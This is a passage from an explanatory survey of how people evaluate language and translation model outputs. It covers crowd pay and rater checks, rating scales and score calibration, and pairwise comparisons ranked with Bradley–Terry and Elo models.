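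Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a test for raters who copy a language model's answers. It needs no known correct answers. The requester has a language model judge the same items, groups the items by the model's answer, and compares the raters within each group. The score is how often two raters agree on the same item minus how often their answers match across different items, so it measures agreement beyond what the model's answers could explain. If the model chose left for 50 pairs, a rater who copied it also chose left for all 50. That rater agrees with a colleague equally often on the same pair and on different pairs, so the score is zero. Two raters who did the work might each choose right on 15 of the 50 pairs, with ten of those pairs in common. They would agree on 80% of pairs, while their answers to different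 pairs would match about 58% of the time, giving a score of 0.22.

The method depends on the requester's model giving answers close to those of the model the raters used. Zhang and colleagues checked this on two sets of subjective labels with five kinds of model. When the two models were the same, human answers were more strongly related to each other than copied answers were, as the method requires. They then added simulated cheaters to the data, and their score was the most robust of those compared at detecting them. The score is designed to detect people who copy or guess on some of their items, and it offers no assurance of detecting someone who forms an opinion and then changes it because of a model's output.

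### Pay and rejection

Most crowd work pays by the piece. For *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation*, workers earned a dollar for 25 ratings, or 4 cents each. To make the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour at that rate, a worker would have to finish a rating every 20 seconds without a break. *Investigating Memorization of Conspiracy Theories in Text Generation* (2021) cites estimates from 2016 and 2018 that Mechanical Turk workers earned an average of $2 to $5 an hour and that only 4% earned more than the minimum wage. Fortune reported that data labellers in Kenya earned as little as a dollar an hour.

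Paying per task also rewards rushing, which the checks are meant to catch. A CrowdRAG-25 rater who finished a questionnaire in ten minutes, the minimum the team accepted, would have earned $33 an hour, two and a half times the average.

Pay varies with the recruiter as well as the task. For *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2026) worked with Karya, an Indian organisation that aims to provide "dignified" digital work. In 2025 Karya recruited 15 chatbot users who spoke Hindi, Kannada or Malayalam, and paid them 20 rupees (about 23 US cents) for each evaluation of a health chatbot's response. These workers also wrote or adapted the questions, at 10 rupees each. Hamna and colleagues criticise platforms such as Prolific and Mechanical Turk, by contrast, for dictating what counts as acceptable work and leaving workers little room to respond.

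On Mechanical Turk, workers whose work was rejected got nothing unless the requester found another way to pay them. Haq and colleagues approved the work of only 47 of the 225 people in their text experiment, and a typical worker had scored about 100 translations by the time of that decision. Workers could not easily contest a rejection, because planted items only work if nobody can tell which they are. Gienapp and colleagues were more lenient in their writing job and paid for some answers that they rejected and left out of the data.

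A rejection can also limit which jobs a worker can get later. Under CrowdRAG-25's filter, someone with 500 past tasks could have had at most four rejections. Ten rejections from a single requester would exclude that person from jobs with the same filter until they had completed more than 1,000 tasks. Kauffman, who organised with the worker-run group Turkopticon, says the group dealt with mass rejections on Mechanical Turk, suspensions by faulty algorithms, and bans on people who shared an internet address, even members of one household. Computer Weekly's *Amazon Mechanical Turk workers suspended without explanation* reported that hundreds of workers lost access to their accounts in May 2024, probably because of a fault in Amazon's payment system.

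Kauffman writes that Amazon and its supporters have argued over the years that Mechanical Turk was never meant to provide a full-time job. She answers that illness left her no meaningful choice in 2015, when few other jobs could be done from home. The closure became public in August 2026, about five weeks before it took effect, and most of the workers she met heard of it from one another. Amazon gave no reason beyond an "assessment" of its services. Spokesperson Montana MacLachlan told reporters that the company remained focused on giving all its customers the best possible experience.

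Demand for human judgments has outlived the site, but buyers are increasingly moving from tasks at a few cents each to selected workforces and expert annotation, according to The Next Web. Krista Pawloski, another Turkopticon organiser, said that Amazon had invested less in the platform as rivals arrived and that many workers had already moved to them. A 2024 European Union directive on platform work, which covers microtask platforms, gave member states until December 2026 to adopt rules on employment status and management by algorithm.

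## Rating one output on a fixed scale

The most direct way to evaluate an output is to ask a rater how good it is. The rater usually scores it without seeing what any other model wrote. Researchers then average each model's scores and rank the models by their averages. They have to choose how many scores to allow and how fully to explain what each one means.

### From yes or no to 100 points

A yes-or-no question is the coarsest scale. It suits a criterion that an output either meets or doesn't, such as containing no violent content, and the result is the share of outputs that meet it. It can't show how badly an output failed.

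A Likert scale, such as LDC's five points for fluency, records some of that difference. Schuff, Vanderlyn and colleagues (2023) explain in *How to do human evaluation* that, strictly speaking, a Likert scale is a set of rating questions about the same quality, and each question is a Likert item. Researchers need several questions to check whether a person's answers are consistent.

Labels are also hard to word. In *Is Machine Translation Getting Better over Time?*, Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2014) cite research showing that ratings depend heavily on the exact wording, and that opposite labels are often not true opposites. They replaced the labels with a statement and asked workers how strongly they agreed with it. The same agreement scale can be used for every criterion, so any bias in the scale is at least the same across criteria.

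*Can machine translation systems be evaluated by the crowd alone* (Graham, Baldwin and colleagues, 2015) describes direct assessment, a method for judging machine translation. A Mechanical Turk worker saw one translation per screen in black, with a human reference translation above it in grey. The worker moved a slider to show how much they agreed with the statement "The black text adequately expresses the meaning of the ...". The slider had 100 positions but no numbers, only marks at the middle and the quarter points. In separate fluency tasks, the worker saw the translation alone with the statement "The text is fluent English". Each task contained 100 translations, and workers couldn't go back to change a score. In a 2014 study, workers averaged 18 seconds for an adequacy judgment and 13 for fluency.

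Graham and colleagues showed one translation at a time because a translation next to a very good one tends to get a lower score. The effect may be minor. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators scored up to four translations on one screen, and a better translation on the screen lowered the scores of the others consistently but only very slightly.

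Magnitude estimation has no top score. The rater sees a reference output with a preset score, say 100, and gives 200 to an output that seems twice as good or 50 to one that seems half as good. In *RankME*, Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018) combined this with ranking by having raters score outputs from several systems against the reference and against one another. They tested the method on 100 outputs from each of three systems that turn structured data into sentences, with three crowd workers rating each output. The table shows agreement between workers, where 1 is perfect.

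| Method | Naturalness | Overall quality | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-point Likert scale | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.78 |
| Magnitude estimation | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| RankME | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.82 |

RankME did best on all three criteria, but the figures in the table come from separate tasks for each criterion. When workers judged all three criteria in one task, RankME's agreement on overall quality was only 0.10. For overall quality, asking about each criterion separately made more difference than changing the scale. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) reports that the three systems came from a contest whose organisers also used RankME to compare all 21 systems, showing crowd workers five outputs at a time.

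A finer scale doesn't help by itself. Han, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Baby Bear*, asked Mechanical Turk workers how positive 100 product reviews were, and collected ten ratings per review with each of three formats. Agreement was 0.74 with either seven labelled points or a slider, and 0.64 with a blank line on which workers clicked. Han and colleagues recommend the slider, but the labelled points did just as well on these figures. Workers were rating the tone of reviews written by people, so the result may not carry over to judging AI outputs. Still, it suggests that magnitude estimation works better because raters have something to compare each output with, rather than because they can choose from more numbers.

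### Anchors and the midpoint

An anchor is a description or example that fixes the meaning of a point on the scale. In magnitude estimation, the reference output is the anchor. Graham and colleagues' slider has almost no anchors, so workers must decide for themselves how bad a translation should be to get a 30.

Zouhar and colleagues kept a scale from 0 to 100 but allowed only multiples of five, and described five bands of scores. At 85 or above, a translation needs little or no proofreading. Between 45 and 60, it conveys the main ideas but needs substantial revision. At 20 or below, someone would have to translate the text again. The bands describe how much work an editor would have to do, so a translator can apply them without guessing what the researchers mean by "good".

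The anchors came with clearer instructions, a tutorial and a colour-coded scale. With all these changes, the average gap between two translators' scores for the same translation fell from 15.9 points to 13.4, although the translators were already used to the older version. They took about 11% longer per segment. The test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the anchors alone. Crowd workers who have never edited a translation might gain less from bands defined by editing work.

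The middle score on a scale is especially hard to interpret. A rater who picks 3 out of 5 may mean that the output is average, that it is good in some ways and bad in others, or that they don't know. A scale with an even number of points, like Novikova and colleagues' six-point scale, has no middle score, but it forces raters without an opinion to lean one way. On Zouhar and colleagues' scale, 50 means a translation with noticeable faults, so a rater who picks it to mean "not sure" records a criticism.

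A slider's starting position may also influence the score. Graham and colleagues started their sliders in the centre, so a worker who clicked through without moving them would give every output a 50. This is why Haq and colleagues looked for sliders that never moved. Han and colleagues' test used a blank line, which has no starting position, but agreement was lower, which suggests that workers found it harder to use consistently.

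### Correcting for lenient and harsh raters

Two raters can agree about which outputs are better and still give them very different scores. Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, studied ratings from the 2022 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), where several people scored the same translations from 0 to 100. The raters used the scale in very different ways. If one model's outputs happen to go mostly to lenient raters, its average will be too high.

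The usual correction expresses each score by its distance from that rater's own average:

z = (score − rater's mean) / rater's standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely a rater's scores spread around their mean. Suppose two raters each score one output, and the outputs come from different models. Rater A is generous and uses a narrow range of scores, while rater B is harsh and uses a wide one.

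| Rater | Rater's mean | Standard deviation | Output | Score | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 10 | Model P | 75 | −0.5 |
| B | 40 | 20 | Model Q | 60 | +1.0 |

Model P is 15 points ahead of Q on the raw scores. Q is ahead after the correction, because 75 is below average for A and 60 is high for B.

This correction is only right if A and B judged outputs of similar quality. If A happened to receive better outputs, the mean of 80 was deserved, and the correction removes a real difference between the outputs along with any difference between the raters. Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, uses three imaginary tasks of four translations each to show that a translation's corrected score depends on what else is in the task. A translation that scores 50 has a z of 0 if the task's scores are 25, 50, 50 and 75, a z of 0.39 if they are 0, 25, 50 and 75, and a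 z of −0.39 if they are 25, 50, 75 and 100.

Graham and colleagues limited this problem by including roughly equal numbers of translations from every system in each task. WMT's organisers did the same until 2019, when they began showing raters the sentences of whole documents in order, so that they could judge each sentence in context. A task then had room for only a few documents, and many tasks didn't include every system. In simulations based on WMT's data, Knowles found that an unusually good or bad system could change how the others ranked, which shouldn't happen if the correction only removes differences between raters.

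A more reliable approach is to have every rater score the same set of outputs, as the 2022 organisers did. Any differences in the scores must then come from the raters. But the requester has to pay many people to judge the same items, and the set must be varied enough to show how each rater treats good and bad outputs.

### Why averaging is contested

Averaging scores assumes that the steps between points are equal. On a three-point scale, a model that scores 1 and 3 has the same average as one that scores 2 twice, which makes sense only if the step from 1 to 2 is worth as much as the step from 2 to 3. Raters may not see the steps as equal. For example, Han and colleagues point out that "strongly negative" may be further from "moderately negative" than "moderately negative" is from "slightly negative".

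Schuff and colleagues describe a long dispute between "ordinalists", who accept only the order of the points, and "intervalists", who also treat the steps between them as equal. An ordinalist would report the median, the middle score when the scores are sorted, because it depends only on their order. Most researchers side with the intervalists without saying so. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) cites a survey in which 31 of 38 papers with Likert scales treated the steps as equal, and only one gave a reason. Converting to z-scores doesn't make unequal steps equal, because it stretches or shrinks all of a rater's steps by the same factor.

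Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also found a problem that remains even when the steps between points are equal. They assume that a rater has an exact opinion of each output and rounds it up to the next point on the scale. Outputs that fall between the same two points then get the same score, even if the rater clearly prefers one. If one system's outputs tend to fall just above a point and another's just below, rounding up favours the first system.

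Suppose opinions of outputs range from 0 to 1, and a three-point scale divides that range at one-third and two-thirds. System X's outputs are always at 0.34. System Y's outputs are at 0.32 in 60% of cases and at 0.99 in the other 40%.

| System | Share of outputs | Value to the rater | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100% | 0.34 | 2 |
| Y | 60% | 0.32 | 1 |
| Y | 40% | 0.99 | 3 |

X's average score is 2 and Y's is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8, so X ranks higher. But the average value of Y's outputs is 0.6 × 0.32 + 0.4 × 0.99 = 0.588, compared with 0.34 for X. Y's worse outputs are almost as good as X's and its better ones are nearly perfect, so almost anyone would choose Y.

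Rounding reverses the order of two systems when it favours the worse one by more than the true difference between their averages. On this scale, Y is truly better by 0.74 of a point, but rounding adds 0.94 of a point more to X's average than to Y's. Since rounding can never add more than one point, a reversal is possible only when the true difference is less than a point. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky note that such small differences are common because new systems are often only slightly better than old ones.

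The example is extreme, however. Real outputs vary, and if each system's outputs are spread fairly evenly between the cuts, rounding raises both averages by about half a point and the effect cancels out. The proof shows that average Likert scores can reverse a preference, but not how often they do.

### The proposed remedies

To remedy these problems, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky first propose a continuous scale. With 100 steps, rounding can shift an average by no more than a hundredth of the range, compared with a fifth on a five-point scale. They also propose showing raters the best and worst possible outputs, so that everyone agrees on what the ends of the scale mean. A single reference in the middle, as in magnitude estimation, only partly solves this. Finally, they require that no single output be bad enough to make a system unusable. For example, a chatbot that occasionally insults customers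 may be worthless to a company even if its average score is high.

These conditions are realistic for translation, where a professional can supply a nearly ideal answer. They are much harder to meet for stories or conversation, where excellent answers can have little in common. For such tasks, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose asking about the systems directly, which they call system-level probabilistic assessment (SPA). A rater reads several outputs from each of two systems and then estimates, for example, the percentage chance that system X is a better writer than system Y. The researchers average the answers and test whether the result differs from 50%. They can also ask for the chance that Y is better than X and exclude anyone whose two answers add up to more than 110%.

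A test of SPA against five-point ratings used 90 crowd workers, who read stories by a person and by four versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. Earlier research gave reason to expect five results. Readers should prefer each larger version to the next smaller one (three results), prefer the human writer to the smallest version, and have no preference between the human writer and the largest. SPA produced all five results, and the ratings produced two.

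This contrast depends on a lenient threshold for statistical significance. SPA's result for the human writer against the smallest version is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. The same is true of the ratings' unexpected result favoring the largest version over the human writer. At 5%, SPA would be right four times and the ratings three times. The experiment also compared SPA only with a five-point scale, so it doesn't show whether a slider would have done better.

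SPA has other limits, several of which Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge. It estimates how likely people are to prefer one system, but not how strongly, and a small improvement may not justify switching. Some people misunderstand percentages. SPA also needs many different raters, since each gives only one opinion about a pair of systems. Raters need to read enough examples, too. In a similar test with images, people who had seen one example from each system were surprisingly certain of their choice, and Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend at least four.

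### HELM Instruct

In HELM Instruct, Zhang and colleagues collected responses from four models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude v1.3 and Cohere's Command-Xlarge-Beta) to seven sets of user requests, with at most 100 requests from each set. For every response, a rater answered one multiple-choice question on each of five criteria, including helpfulness and harmlessness, with each option worth from 1 to 5 points.

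The human ratings came from workers on Mechanical Turk and at Scale AI. On Mechanical Turk, Zhang and colleagues started with 19 workers who had done well in an earlier study and kept the 16 who passed a test on 17 examples. They checked the workers' answers throughout and sent them individual feedback. Two workers rated each response, and each earned 38 cents per rating, or $22.80 an hour at one response a minute. Scale AI recruited its own workers, screened them with the same 17 examples, and checked their work with hidden test items. Two of them also rated each response.

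The screening test on Mechanical Turk was lenient. An answer counted as correct if it was within one point of the researchers' own, and workers needed more than 85% of their answers to be correct. Someone who always answered 4 would be correct on every example the researchers had rated 3, 4 or 5.

Zhang and colleagues also used GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 as automated judges, so both models rated their own responses as well as the others. Across all criteria, correlations between any two of the four sources of ratings (the two models and two groups of workers) ranged from 0.48 to 0.72. GPT-4's ratings correlated more strongly with those of the Mechanical Turk workers (0.66) than with those of Scale's workers (0.56), although both groups had passed a test built on the same examples. The sources differed most on conciseness and understandability. The automated judges gave most responses full marks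 for understandability, while people gave lower scores more often. The automated judges were stricter than people on conciseness and helpfulness.

Zhang and colleagues argue that fixed-scale ratings measure quality in absolute terms, which comparisons between models can't do. At the time, GPT-4 had a score of 1162 on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors choose between two models' answers. That score placed it above other models but couldn't show how complete its answers were. In HELM Instruct, many models were rated close to the maximum for understandability but had more room to improve on helpfulness and conciseness.

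An absolute level of quality is useful to a developer, but it holds only for a given set of questions and raters. A model could get top scores for understandability from an automated judge while people still see room for improvement.

### Cost and comparison over time

Rating also takes fewer judgments relative to pairwise comparison as the number of models grows. Rating ten models' answers to 100 prompts once each takes 1,000 judgments. Comparing every pair of models on every prompt takes 4,500, since ten models make 45 pairs. An eleventh model adds 100 ratings or 1,000 comparisons, though researchers can reduce the number of comparisons by sampling pairs. Graham and colleagues' crowd ratings cost about $40 per translation system for each language direction and criterion.

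Finally, ratings can measure progress. In their 2014 study, Graham and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers rate translations by the best systems from 2007 and 2012, in seven language directions. The average fluency score rose from 53.5 to 58.0. But each year's systems had translated that year's test texts, and the later texts might have been harder. To test this, the researchers had one current system translate both sets. Its fluency score was 64.1 on the 2007 texts and 58.2 on the 2012 texts. They added this difference of 5.9 to the rise of 4.5 and estimated a gain of 10.4 points. The same calculation for adequacy gave 10.3.

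Adding the difference assumes that harder texts lower every system's score by the same number of points. The estimate also required raw scores or z-scores from a single job. A z-score of zero means only that an output was average among those the rater saw, so z-scores from separate jobs can't show whether models have improved.

Raw scores from different years can't safely be compared either. WMT's organisers, quoted by Knowles, say raters adjust their use of the scale to the general quality of the translations they see. As systems improve, a translation that once scored 80 could score lower with equally careful raters. Graham and colleagues avoided this by having the same pool of workers rate the old and new translations together. A developer who wants to compare this year's model with last year's would likewise need to pay for new ratings of the old model's outputs.

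## Choosing between two outputs

A rater who can't decide whether an answer deserves a 3 or a 4 may still find it easy to tell whether it is better than another answer. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain that they used pairwise choices for their public voting site because it is hard to get many different people to apply the same grading standard.

### The answers a rater can give

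In a forced choice, the rater must pick one of the two outputs. Thorleiksdóttir, Renggli and colleagues used this format in *Dynamic Human Evaluation for Relative Model Comparisons* (2021) to compare programs that generate sentences like those in business reviews. Mechanical Turk workers saw two sentences of similar length and chose the more natural one. They earned 2 cents for each choice, which took an estimated eight seconds.

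Workers who see no difference have to guess. Suppose workers prefer model A's output in 30% of pairs, prefer model B's in 10%, and see no difference in the other 60%. If their guesses split evenly, A wins 60% of the forced choices, and the result doesn't show that most of the choices were guesses.

A tie option lets raters report that they have no preference instead of guessing. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had people recruited through Prolific talk to two models at once, then choose model A, model B or a tie on five criteria. Participants chose a tie only 10% of the time when picking the better model overall, but 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety. They had picked their own topics, so few of the conversations may have tested those qualities. A forced choice on that criterion would have based the ranking largely on guesses.

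Some forms also record how strong a preference is, with options such as "much better" and "slightly better". Researchers can then give strong preferences more weight. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) suggests a similar weighting based on raters' confidence. But researchers have to decide how many "slightly better" answers equal one "much better", which raises the same problem as the unequal steps of a Likert scale.

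In a best-worst choice, the rater sees four outputs and picks the best and the worst. These two picks give a preference in five of the six possible pairs, since the best output beats the other three and the two in the middle beat the worst. Reading the same four outputs as two separate pairs would give only two preferences. But the five preferences are less informative than five separate comparisons, because a rater who misjudges the best output gets up to three of them wrong.

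The other outputs on the screen can also affect the choice. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, had language models pick the best of three answers. When the third answer came from a model closely related to one of the other two, it drew votes mostly from that related model's answer. In human ratings, the researchers found a clear effect of this kind for only one pair of models, Claude 2.0 and 2.1.

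### Hiding names and shuffling sides

To prevent favouritism, Chatbot Arena hides the models' names until after the vote, and Chiang and colleagues filter out conversations that mention a model or its developer. Other clues can remain. In Petrova and colleagues' study, the text appeared as the models produced it, so participants could see which was faster.

Raters may also favour the output on one side of the screen. Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Which Prompts Make The Difference?*, therefore assigned outputs to the two positions at random. This stops the bias from helping either model on average, but the bias still pulls win rates towards 50%. For example, if A would win 60% of comparisons judged on quality, but raters click "left" without thinking in a fifth of all comparisons, A wins only 58%.

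Researchers can measure the effect of position by showing some pairs twice with the sides swapped, as the CrowdRAG-25 team did. They can also estimate the advantage of a position together with the models' scores, as *DSArena* (2026) does when it ranks models on data analysis by users' choices.

### From win rates to scores

The simplest summary of the choices is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which raters choose a model's output. It depends on which opponents the model is compared with and how often. Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 comparisons and B beats C in 70 of 100. A's win rate is 60%, and B's is (40 + 70) / 200 = 55%. If there had been 300 comparisons of B with C and B had still won 70% of them, B's win rate would be (40 + 210) / 400 = 62.5%. B would then rank above A, even though A beat it head to head, just because B was compared with the weakest model more often. *The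 Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) makes the same criticism of averaged win rates.

The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, takes the opponents into account. It gives each model a strength score *s*, and the probability that raters prefer model *i* to model *j* is

P(*i* beats *j*) = exp(*s*ᵢ) / (exp(*s*ᵢ) + exp(*s*ⱼ))

The odds of *i* beating *j* are therefore exp(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ), so the gap between their scores is the natural logarithm of those odds. Only the gaps matter, because adding the same number to every score changes no prediction.

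A beat B 60 times and lost 40 times, which gives odds of 1.5 and a gap of ln 1.5 = 0.405. B's gap over C is ln (70/30) = 0.847. The two gaps add up to 1.253, so A's odds of beating C are 3.5. The formula predicts that A will beat C about 78% of the time, although nobody has compared A and C directly.

Leaderboards usually convert the scores to the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. One unit of *s* is 400 / ln 10, or about 174 points.

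| Pair | Result | Odds | Gap in *s* | Gap in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60% (observed) | 1.50 | 0.405 | 70.4 |
| B and C | 70% (observed) | 2.33 | 0.847 | 147.2 |
| A and C | 78% (predicted) | 3.50 | 1.253 | 217.6 |

Chatbot Arena calculated ratings with Elo before switching to Bradley–Terry. In Elo, the winner of each comparison takes points from the loser, and takes more if the win was unexpected. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) points out that newer comparisons count for more than older ones, so the same votes in a different order give different ratings. Giving newer results more weight suits chess players, whose skill changes, better than it suits a fixed version of a language model.

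*Ranking Unraveled* (2024) compared Bradley–Terry and Elo rankings on Chatbot Arena data, using sets of three models in which most voters preferred the first to the second and the second to the third. Bradley–Terry kept all three in that order in 77% of cases and Elo in 68%.

### Fitting the scores

A program chooses the Bradley–Terry scores that make the observed results most probable. With these scores, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. One way to find them is Zermelo's algorithm, which *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) used to rank text generators from human choices. It works with *w* = exp(*s*). Every *w* starts at 1, and each round replaces it with

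new *w*ᵢ = wins of *i* ÷ Σⱼ [*n*ᵢⱼ / (*w*ᵢ + *w*ⱼ)]

where *n*ᵢⱼ is the number of comparisons between *i* and *j*, and the sum covers all of *i*'s opponents.

Suppose the requester now compares A with C 100 times, and A wins 65 instead of the expected 78. In total, A has 125 wins, B 110 and C 65. After one round, the values of *w* are 1.25, 1.10 and 0.65. With more rounds, they settle at about 1.34, 1.08 and 0.58, rescaled to average 1.

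| Pair | Observed | Fitted |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 60% | 55% |
| B beats C | 70% | 65% |
| A beats C | 65% | 70% |

No set of scores can match all three results, so the fitted scores miss each one by about five percentage points. A's lead over B falls from 70 Elo points to 36, even though the votes between A and B haven't changed.

The 65% could be due to chance, which would produce a mismatch at least this large about one time in twelve with 100 comparisons per pair. If the same percentages came from 1,000 comparisons per pair, chance would be a very poor explanation. It would then be more likely that C does better against A than a single score can express, perhaps because raters judge A against B mainly on accuracy and A against C mainly on style.

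Unexpected results affect the fitted scores most. Huang and colleagues found that removing two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes changed which of two GPT-4 versions ranked first. In both votes, the version originally in second place had lost to a model ranked below 40th.

### What to do with ties

The Bradley–Terry formula does not account for ties. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) describes one simple remedy, which is to count a tie as half a win for each model. Another is to drop the ties, and the choice can matter a lot. In the example with 30% wins for A, 10% for B and 60% ties, A's win rate is 60% with half-wins, a lead of 70 Elo points, and 75% without the ties, a lead of 191 points.

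Davidson's model, from 1970, treats a tie as a third possible outcome. If *d* is the gap *s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ, the probabilities are in the proportions

*i* wins : tie : *j* wins = exp(*d*/2) : ν : exp(−*d*/2)

where ν measures how readily raters declare a tie. With a gap of 0.405 and ν = 0.5, the stronger model wins 48% of the time, ties 20% and loses 32%. Ties become rarer as the gap grows. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) offers a more flexible version and reports prediction errors about a hundred times smaller.

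Both half-wins and Davidson's formula treat a tie as a sign that two models are close in strength. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) doubt this in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*. In three sets of public votes, 30% to 40% of the results were ties. In a sample from the largest set, which GPT-4.1 labelled for difficulty and objectivity, ties were about 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. Ties were almost equally likely whether the two models' ratings were close or far apart. Ratings that ignored ties also predicted later results, including ties, slightly better than ratings that counted them.

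Similar outputs also produce more ties. Bakshi and colleagues found ties in 44% of votes between versions of the same model and in 35% of votes between unrelated models. Most of the difference remained when they compared pairs with similar gaps in strength. If both models give the same correct answer to an easy question, the tie is little evidence of how they would compare on a hard one.

### Where the assumptions fail

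Bradley–Terry assumes that one score per model is enough to predict how often one model beats another. Bakshi and colleagues tested this on 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes by comparing head-to-head results with those implied by each model's record against other opponents. The two agreed well on average for unrelated models, but when the models were related, the better one won more often than implied. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, compared with the 60.3% implied by their results against other models.

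One explanation is that raters compare near-copies on the few details that differ, so a model that is better on those details wins consistently. A comparison with an unrelated model depends more on taste. Bakshi and colleagues show the pattern but can't confirm its cause.

Correcting for it barely changes the order of the leaderboard, because most votes are between unrelated models. The correction matters more to a developer deciding whether a new version is better than the old one. In simulations, about 260 direct votes between two related models estimated the win rate with a typical error of three points, and more votes would reduce the error further. Votes comparing the two models with other opponents left an error of 2.5 points, no matter how many votes there were.

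Results can also form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No scores can reproduce this, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. Suppose a third of raters rank the models A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Every rater is consistent, yet A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. Bradley–Terry gives all three models the same score and predicts an even split for every pair. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that cycles can also arise when different qualities decide different comparisons.

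Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, measured this kind of inconsistency in 15,001 decisive Chatbot Arena votes on 32 models. If one score per model is enough, the log odds sum to zero around any loop of models. Inconsistency around loops made up 4.2% of the variation in the results, compared with 2.5% expected from chance. This inconsistency is statistically significant but small, and it includes both full cycles and mismatches like the 65% in the example.

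Even without a full cycle, a Bradley–Terry fit can put the wrong model first. In an example adapted from Xing, A beats B and C in 55 of 100 comparisons each, while B beats C in 73 of 100. When all pairs meet equally often, Bradley–Terry ranks models by total wins, so B comes first with 118 wins to A's 110, even though A beat both opponents. This could happen if raters easily notice where B is better than C but struggle to see where A is better.

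The fit also treats every judgment as independent. The busiest CrowdRAG-25 rater judged 46 pairs, and if that person disliked bulleted lists, that could have influenced many of their answers. Researchers learn less from 46 judgments by one person than from one judgment each by 46 people, so the fit makes the scores look more certain than they are.

Finally, a single set of scores treats all raters as alike. Petrova and colleagues found that age made the most difference of the three rater characteristics they studied. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) argues that one overall ranking can misrepresent users who want very different things from a model.

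If researchers record who the raters are, they can estimate adjustments for each group, as Petrova and colleagues did. Without that information, they can't identify the types of rater from pairwise choices, according to a result cited in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*. They would need rankings of three or more outputs, which is a reason to consider showing raters more than two.

### Spending fewer judgments

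With *n* models there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so Petrova and colleagues' 28 models form 378 pairs. Collecting 100 judgments per pair would require 37,800 judgments for one criterion.

Bradley–Terry doesn't need results for every pair, as long as a chain of comparisons connects all the models. With adaptive pairing, a program uses the results so far to decide which pairs to show next. Chiang and colleagues choose each pair with a probability proportional to

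√(*v*/*n*) − √(*v*/(*n* + 1))

where *v* measures how much the pair's results vary and *n* is now the number of comparisons it has had. This is roughly how much one more vote would reduce the uncertainty about the pair. If two pairs have equally variable results, one with 10 comparisons is about 30 times as likely to come up as one with 100.

Petrova and colleagues used TrueSkill, a rating system designed to match players on Xbox Live. TrueSkill estimates each model's strength and the uncertainty of that estimate, and they used both to pick the pairs whose outcome was hardest to predict.

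Adaptive pairing makes raw win rates even less useful, because a strong model may mostly face other strong models. It can also affect the fitted scores when one score per model can't fully account for the votes, since the fit then depends on which pairs appear most often. Chiang and colleagues correct for this by giving less weight to votes on pairs that were more likely to be shown.

Requesters can also reduce the number of judgments they need by choosing prompts on which the outputs differ. Boubdir and colleagues ranked prompts by how much two models differed in the probabilities they had assigned to the words of their own outputs. When the models were two sizes of Google's Flan-T5, raters declared 54% fewer ties on the fifth of prompts with the largest differences than on randomly chosen prompts.

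That was the best result. The same measure cut ties by 22% between two sizes of another model, Dolly. When Flan-T5 was compared with Dolly, the measure gave slightly more ties than random selection, while an alternative measure cut them by about 10%. Models from different families tied less often to begin with, so there were fewer ties to remove.

The selected prompts also misrepresent ordinary use. If models A and B answer 80% of requests equally well and A wins 70% of the comparisons on the other 20%, selecting only that 20% gives A a 70% win rate. Across all requests, with ties counted as half-wins, its win rate is only 54%. Boubdir and colleagues acknowledge this kind of bias and recommend using their method to decide which prompts to judge first, rather than which to leave out.

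Requesters can also save money by collecting judgments only until the result is clear. Thorleiksdóttir and colleagues collected ten judgments on each of 500 pairs of sentences, then repeatedly drew samples from them to see when they could have stopped. They required the better model's lead to be large enough for 99.9% confidence. With one rater per pair, an easy comparison needed 19 judgments on average, and a harder one needed 356 in one run and 281 in another. Using five raters per pair and taking the majority raised the number for the easy comparison to 70. The 99.9% figure is too optimistic if the requester checks after every answer, because each check is another chance to stop on a lead that arose by chance.

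### What a choice leaves out

When workers must choose between two answers, one wins even if both are useless, and that win counts as much as a win between two excellent answers. A model can therefore rank first without being good enough to use.

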